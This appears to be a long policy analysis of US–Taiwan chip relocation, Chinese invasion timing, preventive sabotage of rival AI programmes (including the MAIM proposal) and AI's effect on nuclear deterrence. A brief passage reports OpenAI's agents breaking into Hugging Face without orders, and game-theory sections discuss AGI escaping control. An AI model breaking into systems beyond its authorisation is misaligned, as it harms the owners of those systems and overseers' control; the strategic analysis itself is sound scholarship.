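The American government wants to depend less on Taiwan and has used tariffs to speed this up. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal that capped the general American tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent. In return, Taiwan's technology companies as a group promised at least $250 billion of direct investment in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government promised credit guarantees for another $250 billion. HotHardware's *TSMC May Build 12 Arizona Chip Fabs And 4 Packaging Plants* mistakenly attributes both promises to TSMC.

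The deal also rewards companies for building in the United States. While a Taiwanese company is building an American plant, it can import chips equal to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the special tariffs on semiconductors. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could import 50,000 wafers' worth of chips from Taiwan each month without paying those tariffs. After the plant opens, the allowance falls to 1.5 times capacity, or 30,000 wafers' worth. The Supreme Court's February ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs did not affect these chip tariffs, because they rest on a different law.

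Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to move 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, answered in February that this was impossible.

TSMC's progress in Arizona supports her. In July the company added $100 billion to its planned investment there, bringing the total to $265 billion, but gave no timetable for the new plants, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*. The table below draws on TechSpot, Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), UDN's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠* and EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026). The "nanometre" labels refer to generations of manufacturing technology, and newer generations have smaller numbers.

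| Arizona plant | Process | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | In production and contributing to profits |
| Second | 3 nm | Equipment due in late 2026, output in 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm family | Equipment due in September 2027 |
| Fourth | 2 nm family | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Fifth | 2 nm or newer | Ground-breaking scheduled for 4 December 2026 |
| First packaging plant | CoWoS and similar | Due by 2029 |

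TSMC also operates a factory in Japan and is building a second one there and one in Germany, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. Customer demand will determine when the new factories open.

Taiwan's government tries to keep the newest chip technology at home. In April 2025 its legislature amended the Industrial Innovation Act to let officials block investments abroad that might harm national security. Officials have generally required TSMC's overseas plants to stay at least one generation behind its plants in Taiwan, a policy called "N-1". In late 2025 a senior science official described a stricter "N-2" policy, which requires a two-generation gap.

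TSMC has mass-produced 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan since late 2025, so its 4-nanometre plant in Arizona satisfies either version of the rule. The 3-nanometre plant due there in 2027 will be only one generation behind unless Taiwan counts TSMC's coming 1.6-nanometre process as a new generation. Taiwanese officials could therefore let TSMC make more advanced chips in Arizona if the US government presses them.

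Critics in Taiwan of moving chip production to America worry that the United States would have less reason to defend the island if it had its own factories. Others reply that it will need Taiwan for years. The research firm TrendForce forecast that Taiwan's share of advanced capacity would fall only from 68 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2027, while America's would rise from 12 to 17 per cent, according to Evertiq. These shares include chips several generations old, so Taiwan's share of the newest ones should be higher. Cost also slows the move. Even with subsidies, American plants for older chips cost about 10 per cent more to build than Taiwanese ones and up to 35 per cent more to run, according to Haver Analytics.

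American interest in Taiwan also predates American interest in Taiwanese chips. Taiwan is part of the island chain from Japan to the Philippines that American planners see as a barrier to Chinese naval power. If the United States abandoned Taiwan, Japan would have good reason to doubt American promises.

But if the critics are right that American commitment will weaken in the 2030s as chip production in Arizona expands, Beijing would have a reason to wait, since it could face a less determined opponent later. Relocation might therefore make an attack less likely in the next few years, even if it leaves Taiwan more exposed in the long run.

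### Arms sales and the Shenzhen meeting

Arms sales are a more immediate sign of American commitment than factories. US law requires the government to provide Taiwan with defensive weapons. Trump approved $11.1 billion of sales in December 2025 but has held back a further package worth about $14 billion since he visited Beijing in May 2026. He called the further package a "negotiating chip". That is hard to reconcile with the assurance the United States gave Taiwan in 1982 that it would not consult Beijing about arms sales.

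American officials have given conflicting explanations for the delay in arms sales to Taiwan. The acting navy secretary, Hung Cao, told senators in May that the United States was ensuring it had enough munitions for the war with Iran. The next day, a source told Taiwan's news agency that the delay had no connection to the war, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump soon to decide on Taiwan arms sales*. In September, analysts said Washington could hold off because Trump was due to meet Xi twice more that year (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026)).

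Trump had still not approved the arms package for Taiwan in late October, and officials were leaning towards splitting it into smaller sales, according to UA.News' *Trump has yet to approve $14 billion Taiwan arms sale*. The package is likely to include Patriot missiles and radar for Taiwan's new air defence system, which would presumably help protect the chip plants. UA.News also reports that a record sale could endanger the trade truce. If that risk is why Trump is holding back, China's control over rare-earth licences is helping it keep weapons from Taiwan.

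Taiwan came up at all three of Trump's meetings with Xi between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, Xi told Trump that mishandling the issue could lead to "clashes and even conflicts", according to WXXI News' *China's leader warns Trump* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the United States to do the "right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump replied that the US does not support "Taiwan independence", according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence* notes that Xinhua did not quote Trump at greater length or say whether the two had reached any new understanding.

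Trump's reported words match the long-standing American policy of not supporting Taiwan's independence. In September, Chinese officials had urged Washington to go further and say that it opposes independence. Doing so would side with Beijing on how the dispute may end, while the existing policy leaves that question open.

### When China might attack

In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the region, said China wanted to be ready to invade Taiwan within six years. Officials and journalists came to call this period the "Davidson window" (Yang, *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan*, 2026). In late 2025 the Pentagon still believed that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, according to *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (Army Times, 2026).

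American estimates have since become less alarming. In its annual threat assessment of March 2026, ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. It added that Chinese officials see a landing as extremely challenging, with a high risk of failure. The Washington Times (2026) reported that some China experts considered the judgement faulty. Outsiders will find the dispute hard to settle, because the public version of the assessment includes little of the reasoning.

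By October, American officials considered an invasion before 2028 "increasingly unlikely", according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report based on four unnamed sources. They gave two main reasons. Xi's purge of the armed forces had delayed preparations and left only two active members, including Xi, on a military commission that once had seven. Beijing also wanted to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election would produce a friendlier government. One official said 2028 could become "pretty sporty" if President Lai Ching-te won again.

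These estimates mainly concern an invasion, but a blockade would be easier for China. In a CSIS survey published in January 2024, about four in five American experts thought China could already carry out a blockade, while only about a quarter thought it could invade successfully. The experts were judging China's ability, not its intentions, and the March assessment gives no separate likelihood for a blockade.

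None of the published estimates seems to have changed because of AI policy. ODNI lists China's military readiness, Taiwan's politics and the chance of American intervention as factors in Beijing's decision. It mentions chips only as something a war would disrupt. In ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the intelligence director told senators that China aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030, but she did not connect this to Taiwan. The March and October estimates came before the November chip rule, so they cannot show how Beijing will respond to it.

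AI could still affect the timing of an attack. If Chinese leaders believed that AI would soon give American forces an overwhelming advantage, they might choose to attack Taiwan before it did. Trump encouraged such thinking on 20 November when he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his government's name for AI.

The usual reply is that Beijing's claim to Taiwan long predates AI. Xi told Trump in November 2025 that Taiwan's return to China was part of the settlement after the Second World War, according to The Straits Times' *Xi tells Trump that Taiwan’s ‘return’ is key to post-war order*. This explains why China wants the island, but AI could still make the claim more urgent. A stronger reply is that an invasion would do little to stop American AI in time. It would cut off new chips, but American laboratories would keep the ones they have, and China might lose the war before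 the American lead shrank.

That reply depends on how quickly AI develops. If Brundage is right that computers will do almost every computer-based task by the end of 2027, Chinese leaders could face a sudden shift in power just as Taiwan votes in January 2028. TSMC does not expect to package advanced chips in Arizona until about a year later, so American AI companies would still depend on Taiwan for most of their new chips.

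## Attacking or sabotaging a rival's AI programme

A government that feared a rival's AI programme could attack it directly by bombing data centres, cutting off their electricity or corrupting a model while it trains. Such an attack could stop American AI faster than an invasion of Taiwan would. Some strategists worry that it would start a war between great powers. Others want both powers to threaten such attacks openly, in the hope that neither will then try to build a superintelligence alone.

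### When a declining state attacks

Powell gives a general condition for war between states whose relative power is changing. In the model, two states divide a stream of benefits, such as the income from a territory, and neither can commit to a future division. Either can fight to secure a share permanently, but fighting destroys part of what they are dividing. They go to war if power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides together would lose by fighting. Powell shows that this condition accounts for all three commitment problems Fearon described.

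A simplified version is easier to work with. Let p<sub>1</sub> be the declining state's chance of winning a war today and p<sub>2</sub> its chance after the shift. Let c be its cost of war as a share of the prize, and δ the weight it gives to the future, between 0 and 1. The state attacks now if

p<sub>1</sub> − c > (1 − δ) + δ × max(0, p<sub>2</sub> − c).

The left side is the value to the declining state of fighting today. The right side is the best it can expect from peace. Its rival can give it the whole prize for the present period, which has a weight of 1 − δ. After that, the stronger rival offers only what the declining state could get by fighting, or nothing if that value is negative.

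The table sets δ at 0.9 and gives the declining state an even chance of winning today.

| Later chance of winning | Cost of war | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Attack |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.325 | Bargain |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | −0.10 | 0.10 | Bargain |

The state attacks if it expects a large fall, while a small expected fall leaves room for a deal. If war costs enough, the state does not attack however far it expects to fall. For a fall to 0.10, war must cost at least two-fifths of the prize to rule out an attack.

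Leaders would rarely be certain of such a fall. Suppose war costs 0.2 and the state's chance of winning will either drop to 0.10 or stay at 0.5. Attacking now is worth 0.30. Waiting is worth 0.10 if the chance drops and 0.37 if it doesn't, so attacking is better only if the state thinks the drop is more than about 26 per cent likely.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, derive a similar threshold for a different fear, that a state which seems restrained will turn aggressive once it is dominant. Its rival attacks if it thinks the probability of this is greater than c/V, where c is the loss from a preventive conflict and V is what the rival would lose if the dominant state exploited its position. If V is five times c, the rival attacks when it thinks the probability is above 20 per cent.

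The simplified formula makes war look too likely, because it assumes that the rising state will later keep everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's own model of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers and keeps those savings, so it loses less by waiting. Powell also treats the cost of war as the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a state that expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.5 to 0.10 still attacks, because attacking is worth 0.40 to it and waiting about 0.35. It does not attack if it expects a fall of less than 33 percentage points, whereas in the simplified version, with a cost of 0.2, a fall of 8 points is enough. If war destroys two-fifths of the prize, the total when each side loses a fifth, the declining state prefers to wait even when it expects the fall to 0.10, because attacking is worth 0.30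 and waiting 0.51. Whether a state attacks therefore depends heavily on the terms it expects from a stronger rival.

Powell describes two other ways in which a commitment problem can lead to war. One is the cost of deterrence. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the expense of indefinitely staying ahead of the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into a kind of dictatorship. He apparently thought the United States could deter a Soviet attack but doubted it could afford to do so for ever. A country that had to rebuild its defences every time its rival's AI improved could face a similar problem.

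Leaders who expect to lose power at home may go to war if winning would improve their chances of staying in office, even when a settlement would be better for the country. A government that had promised the public that it would win the AI race might lose power if it agreed to come second.

### RAND's assessment for AGI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether the approach of AGI would tempt states to attack. RAND published a version of their study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They use four variables:

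- the shift in power that leaders expect, including how large it is and how quickly it comes;
- how well an attack would prevent the shift;
- what the attack would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

Powell's model treats war as a contest that settles who gets the prize, so it leaves out how well an attack works. Bombing a data centre settles much less, since the attacker spends resources on the raid and may still face the same rival two years later.

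Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to AGI and conclude that war is unlikely. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This is surprising because most accounts of an AI war begin with a desperate country that is falling behind.

The simplified formula suggests one reason. In one example, a country with AGI would win a war nine times out of ten and lose only a tenth of the prize by fighting, but its chance of winning would fall to one half if its rival caught up. Attacking is then worth 0.80 to the leader and waiting 0.46. A country without AGI would expect a lower chance of winning and greater losses from fighting, so it has less to gain from attacking even if it has more to fear. Nuclear weapons would greatly increase the losses from an attack by either country, unless AI could disable them.

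The early nuclear era is somewhat reassuring about whether a leading state would attack a rival's programme. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet programme. American officials studied an attack on China's programme in the early 1960s, but the United States did not carry one out. But nuclear weapons could not improve themselves, and leaders who expected AGI to do so within months would feel more pressure to act.

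In the published version, the risk is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect it to arrive quickly and give the first country to develop it a lasting lead. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, warns in the newsletter *Import AI 430* that government advisers who convince leaders that AI will transform the world may therefore also make an attack more likely. Clark adds that the risk falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because the country behind would have time to catch up.

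Leaving leaders uninformed is no safer, because a president who first learned what AI could do from an intelligence report about China might have only weeks to decide how to respond. Advisers could reduce the danger more honestly by explaining how uncertain it is that AI would give any country a decisive advantage. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make it hard to defeat a great power decisively. If policymakers share that conclusion, preventive conflict should be unlikely. But President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests that he does not share it.

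A RAND paper on preventive action, whose abstract appears in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, notes that uncertainty about AGI might increase the pressure to attack, because leaders can imagine the worst, or might discourage them from taking a great risk against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

A state that is falling behind in AI has less reason to attack the leader if it can steal the leader's work. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage could make any advantage in AI short-lived, and bombing a laboratory would destroy the models that the attacker's spies were copying. Better security at American laboratories, which most people consider desirable, could therefore remove one of China's reasons not to attack.

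Foreign governments may also misjudge who controls a powerful model. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that beat the best human Go players. The analysts treated a private company's achievement as an extension of American state power. Beijing could make the same assumption about a breakthrough at OpenAI or Anthropic, even if the White House had no advance knowledge of it.

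### A race that the risk of disaster does not slow

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a disaster, however large, would not make rivals slow down if the disaster would harm both sides equally and the race had already begun. He models two players who choose when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy it gets nearly all the benefits, but if the system escapes control, both players suffer the same ruin.

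For example, suppose the first player to deploy has a 70 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which both players lose 500. A player who deploys first expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 500 = −80. A player who waits while its rival deploys expects −150, because it bears the same risk with no chance of the gain. Deploying first is better by 70. If both players would lose 5,000 in a disaster, the figures are −1,430 and −1,500. The difference is still 70, because a player's expected loss from a disaster is the same whichever player deploys.

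Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had. The region grows as the potential disaster gets worse. With a disaster loss of 500, deployment has a negative expected value for any prize below about 214. Raising the loss to 5,000 raises that threshold to about 2,143, and the players still race. Tan also expects that smaller accidents, which many people hope would serve as warnings, would not slow the race as long as the winner still took everything.

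Tan contrasts this with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. A state that does not launch its missiles usually avoids the catastrophe, so a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to hold back. In Tan's race, a player that holds back gains no safety because its rival deploys anyway.

The model depends on this assumption. In the example, suppose that waiting reduced the chance of disaster from 30 to 20 per cent, perhaps because the rival felt less hurried and tested its system for longer. Waiting would then be better than deploying first if each player would lose more than 700 in a disaster. If the disaster were anything like human extinction, even a small influence over the rival's caution would restore the ordinary reason for restraint. The cancellation therefore holds only in a race where neither side believes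 it can affect the other.

RAND's game-theory study of the AGI race lets each country choose whether to accelerate at all. In Tan's summary, the countries reach a stable agreement to develop AGI safely if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. He says his own model describes a later stage, when the rival accelerates by default, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Together they suggest that an agreement would be much easier to reach before governments think a race is under way.

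Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a penalty for unsafe deployment, which would end the suicide region if it were twice the cost of the disaster to one player, because the disaster would harm both. The second is for the winner to share the prize. If each player in the example received 50 regardless of who deployed first, neither would have a reason to hurry. Both remedies are easier to apply to companies than to great powers, because no court could fine the United States or China, and neither country could be sure that the other would keep a promise to share the benefits of AGI.

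A government in such a race could also try to stop its rival from deploying. In the example, a player about to lose expects a payoff of −150, and successful sabotage would bring that back to zero. The player might therefore accept a considerable risk of retaliation.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrence regime called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states respond to a rival's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

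They argue that such a bid threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. If the country keeps control of a superintelligence, it could dominate its rivals. If it loses control, the AI could endanger everyone. Either way, a rival that wants to survive has a reason to stop the project, and it can choose from a ladder of increasingly aggressive measures:

1. Spies and hackers find out what the rival's laboratories are building.
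2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage a model, its training data or the equipment.
3. Open cyberattacks disable power stations or the cooling of data centres.
4. Missiles or drones destroy the data centres.
5. The state threatens targets unrelated to AI, as it might in any other confrontation between great powers.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that the lower steps would usually be enough. They also claim that MAIM already describes the AI powers' position, because sabotaging a project is relatively easy. A training run can depend on tens of thousands of chips working together for months, as well as on electricity, cooling and employees with access to the model, and a saboteur needs to find only one weakness among these. If both governments understand this, each should expect an attempt at sole control of superintelligence to fail, and neither should try.

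*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends several measures to make the threat of sabotage less dangerous. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They would build large data centres far from cities to reduce deaths if a strike occurred. They could also permit inspections, which might let a country show that a large project was harmless.

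The strategy is more restrained than a race for dominance, since its purpose is to keep any state from winning. It also accounts for China's ability to affect whether American plans succeed, which advocates of a crash programme tend to overlook. But the threat works only if a state can identify a dangerous project in time, disable it, and convince its rival that it would risk doing so.

### Whether rivals can see enough

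In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence, Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely and thinks American laboratories probably cannot keep it from tracking their technical progress. Brundage judges that the leading companies could not stop a capable state from stealing their models, which supports Delaney's view. Satellites can also reveal a large data centre, along with its power lines and cooling equipment.

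A satellite cannot show whether the chips in a data centre are serving a chatbot to millions of customers or training a system that could design its own successor. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, 2025) includes limited visibility among the main differences between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Missiles leave traces that intelligence agencies know how to count, but a better training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads and some computer code.

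Delaney notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that large language models can lead to superintelligence. Chinese spies could therefore report accurately on an American laboratory while officials in Beijing dismissed the reports. If the sceptics suddenly changed their minds, China might go from complacency to alarm too quickly for diplomacy.

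The opposite mistake, attacking a project that does not exist, would be worse. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it wrongly believed that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes. Claims about secret AI projects would be even harder to check, because inspectors might find only ordinary computers whether or not the claims were true. A government could also mistake a chief executive's boast to potential investors for evidence of a secret project. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would therefore benefit greatly from inspections, but two governments that trusted each other enough to allow them might be able to agree on limits without threatening sabotage.

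### Where to draw the line

AI development has no threshold comparable to the one in nuclear deterrence, which is unusually clear because everyone would notice a nuclear explosion. An "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" could mean a very large training run, a secret government laboratory or a system that does most of its developer's research. Each of these could also be part of an ordinary commercial project.

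The most obvious place to draw the line is the point at which AI can carry out AI research without people and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that this process could produce a sudden lead. However, companies automate research one task at a time, so there may be no particular day when a rival could say it had begun. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that deterrence requires a line that states can observe and that leaves them enough time to act, which means drawing it well before the dangerous stage.

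An earlier line would be easier to see but would forbid more. For instance, a limit on the computing power used in a single training run could catch a company building a better translation service. The United States would be unlikely to accept Chinese sabotage of that project as legitimate. It might not even believe that China did it because it feared superintelligence, since the sabotage would also help Chinese companies catch up.

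Supporters can reply that deterrence has often worked without exact red lines. During the Cold War, neither superpower knew precisely what the other would fight over in Berlin, and the uncertainty encouraged caution. But both knew that the city was in dispute and could see troops moving towards it. With AI, a country might cross its rival's red line without learning that it existed, and a warning after the breakthrough would come too late to prevent it.

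### Whether sabotage would work

A national AI programme is much harder to disable than a single data centre. Iran showed how fragile individual sites are when its drones disabled Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. But American companies own many large data centres in different states and countries, and can copy a trained model between them in hours. After a strike on one site, the researchers would still have their methods and their most recent saved version of the model.

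Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that rate continued, a country that lost half its computing power in an attack could make up for the loss in about eight months, even if it replaced none of the chips. Losing 30 per cent would set it back about four months. These figures are rough, and the true delay could be longer because researchers also need chips to discover better methods. Even so, an attacker would have to destroy a very large share of the country's computing power to delay its AI programme by several years.

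Secret sabotage could be more effective while it lasted. Stuxnet, a computer worm exposed in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges by making them spin at the wrong speeds. A similar attack on an AI laboratory might introduce small errors into its calculations and make its engineers waste months looking for the fault. But Iran replaced its centrifuges and carried on enriching uranium. Laboratories would also learn from an attack, so the same method might not work again.

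Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage alone would stop a determined state. Defenders can also make sabotage harder in several ways. The published RAND study, in a passage Clark quotes, recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" so that AGI does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller favour resilience for the same reason.

MAIM's threat is credible only while both countries' projects remain vulnerable. In a 1972 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar arrangement by agreeing to limit missile defences and leave most of their cities exposed. By then, each had proved over several years that it could build enough missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Nobody has negotiated an equivalent treaty for data centres. Companies also have commercial reasons to protect their property from fires, criminals and foreign spies, and their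 governments encourage them to.

The risk of an attack could be particularly high when a vulnerability is about to disappear. If China thought it could disable American data centres this year but not next, it would have a reason to act before the defences were ready. The United States could reduce that risk by strengthening its sites early and gradually, while its lead in AI is still too small to alarm its rivals.

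### Whether the victim would retaliate

No nuclear power has ever bombed another's data centres, so any prediction about the response is partly guesswork. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 without starting a large war, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A missile strike on data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power's homeland, and its government would face strong pressure to respond, even if the attacker justified the strike by pointing to superintelligence.

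Secret sabotage is less likely to provoke an immediate response, because the victim may not know who did it or even that it happened. The simplified formula can show why sabotage might tempt a state that would never choose open war. Take the case in which the loss from war is 0.6 and the state expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.10. War is worth −0.10, waiting is worth 0.10, and sabotage that delays the shift by one period is worth 0.19. If the state were sure the operation would work and could ignore its expense, it would gain from sabotage as long as the chance of it leading to war was below about 31 per cent. If the operation had only an even chance of working, the limit would be about 18 per cent.

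These figures come from invented inputs and are not estimates for China or the United States. They show that a state could rationally accept a sizeable risk of a war it badly wanted to avoid. Each act of sabotage might seem worth that risk, even if a long series of them would make war likely.

Secrecy also weakens deterrence. China can threaten to sink a ship and still be able to sink it, but proving that it has access to an American laboratory's network would help the laboratory cut off that access. The most effective forms of sabotage are therefore the hardest to use as threats, and visible threats, such as missiles, are the most likely to cause a war.

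*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examines how far MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction. The two threats differ in timing. Under mutual assured destruction, a state promises to retaliate after a nuclear attack. MAIM requires it to threaten an attack in peacetime because of something its rival is building, and the threat is credible only if its leaders seem willing to start the fighting. Mazarr objects particularly to this feature and proposes his mix of restraint and resilience instead.

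Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, defending MAIM in 2025, claimed that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". Patell and Guest, who quote the line, object that it ignores the possibility of building such trust deliberately. The disagreement is partly about how frightened governments will be. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme of opinion on the likelihood of preventive conflict, and work by Burdette and others at the low extreme. If Burdette is right, threats of sabotage would add a danger that hardly exists now, whereas if Hendrycks is right, governments will consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and agreeing on rules for it may be better than improvising.

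AI could make it harder to tell who was behind an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without orders from any government. If they had broken into a Chinese company's servers instead, Beijing could easily have mistaken this for American sabotage. A laboratory could also suspect foreign hackers when a large training run failed because of a faulty cable. A government that had announced it was ready to sabotage rival projects would struggle to convince others that it was not responsible.

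Espionage against AI laboratories is almost certain to continue, and covert sabotage seems much more likely than bombing. Both are compatible with peace, since the great powers have long hacked each other's networks without going to war. The risk of war would rise sharply if a government believed that a rival was within months of a decisive advantage and that covert methods had failed. It would then have to choose between accepting defeat and escalating against a nuclear-armed state, with little time to check whether it was right about the rival's AI.

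## AI and nuclear deterrence

A government considering bombing a rival's data centres must expect that the rival could respond with nuclear weapons. That threat depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If AI took this ability away from one great power, a rival would have much less to fear from starting a war with it.

### Why a second strike keeps nuclear powers from attacking

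Nuclear states protect their weapons by hiding some on submarines, moving others around on trucks and burying the rest in concrete silos. An attacker cannot be sure of destroying them all, and a few surviving weapons could destroy its largest cities.

In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed politics because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Before 1945 a state that weak would have needed a powerful ally. Fearon compares earlier wars between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. He says a conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more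 about the outcome may outbid the stronger one.

Tan gives a simple condition for a first strike, which he contrasts with his AGI race. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, V the gain if it does, D the loss from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the expense of attacking. The strike pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

The table sets D at 1,000 and ignores I.

| Chance of disarming the enemy | Gain needed to justify a strike |
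|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 111 |
| 99% | 10 |

AI could weaken deterrence without making a first strike certain to succeed. Raising the chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent reduces the gain needed to justify a strike by a factor of nine. But a 10 per cent chance of losing their country's main cities would still deter nearly any leader, because no plausible gain comes close to that loss.

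### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

To disarm Russia or China, an attacker would have to find every missile submarine and mobile launcher and destroy them, along with the silos and bombers, at nearly the same time. AI might help with the search by combining faint signals from sonar, radar and satellites faster than human analysts can.

Destroying all of a rival's nuclear forces in one attack is very hard because there are so many targets. If an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 60 submarines and launchers, it would destroy all 60 about 5 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent each, the chance is still only 55 per cent, and a single surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one software fault could spoil the whole attack, or one breakthrough in sonar could expose the whole submarine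 fleet.

The defender can add decoys, move its launchers more often and keep some bombers in the air. Fearon also relays a suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships cannot follow.

Protections for nuclear-armed submarines may be harder to build in time than to invent. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI greatly sped up military research, an attacker could find a weakness in the submarines long before shipyards had corrected it. The defender would probably have to rely at first on decoys and changes in patrol routes, which would be quicker.

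### Missile defence

A national missile defence has to detect a launch, tell warheads from decoys and hit nearly all the warheads. AI could help most with the second task. But if an enemy fired 300 warheads, a defence that stopped 99 per cent of them would still let about three through.

The same defence is more threatening when combined with a first strike. If the attacker first destroyed 270 of those 300 warheads, the defence would face only 30 and would have a 74 per cent chance of stopping every one. A rival may therefore fear even an imperfect defence.

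A state can respond to missile defences by building more warheads and decoys, or missiles that change course in flight. It can also use weapons other than missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American defences. Fearon adds that states could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. This might preserve deterrence, but the state could lose control of a hidden device, and its discovery could start the war it was meant to prevent.

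### Breaking into command and control

An attacker could also block the enemy's launch orders instead of destroying its missiles. It would have to enter the enemy's command networks, stay hidden and cut every route for orders at the right moment. Fearon notes that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the enemy recovered.

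The main countermeasure against hacking is to keep nuclear systems physically separate from other networks. Governments can also combine encryption with printed tables of random codes, which hackers cannot read remotely. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. These arrangements make it harder to block retaliation, but also harder to stop a mistaken launch.

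The *Cyber Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022), from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, supports a US "failsafe" review of these dangers. It urges every nuclear state to prioritise cybersecurity when modernising its weapons and to give leaders more time to check a warning.

A general who fears that an enemy has hacked his network cannot be sure that his own attack will work. Fearon thinks this doubt could make war slightly less likely if the two sides were about equally good at hacking. But in a crisis, a government that found an intruder in its nuclear network would struggle to tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing an attack.

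### Fearon's case that countermeasures would hold

Fearon believes these countermeasures would work even against superintelligence. He objects to arguments that assume AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, because no policy could protect against such a machine. He instead asks what a superintelligence could not do.

An AI could not predict a choice that a general makes by flipping a coin in private, or events that depend on countless interactions nobody can observe. The outcome of a disarming strike is especially hard to forecast because thousands of steps must work the first time and nobody can rehearse them against the real enemy. An AI could simulate a strike, but it would have no real attacks to check the simulations against.

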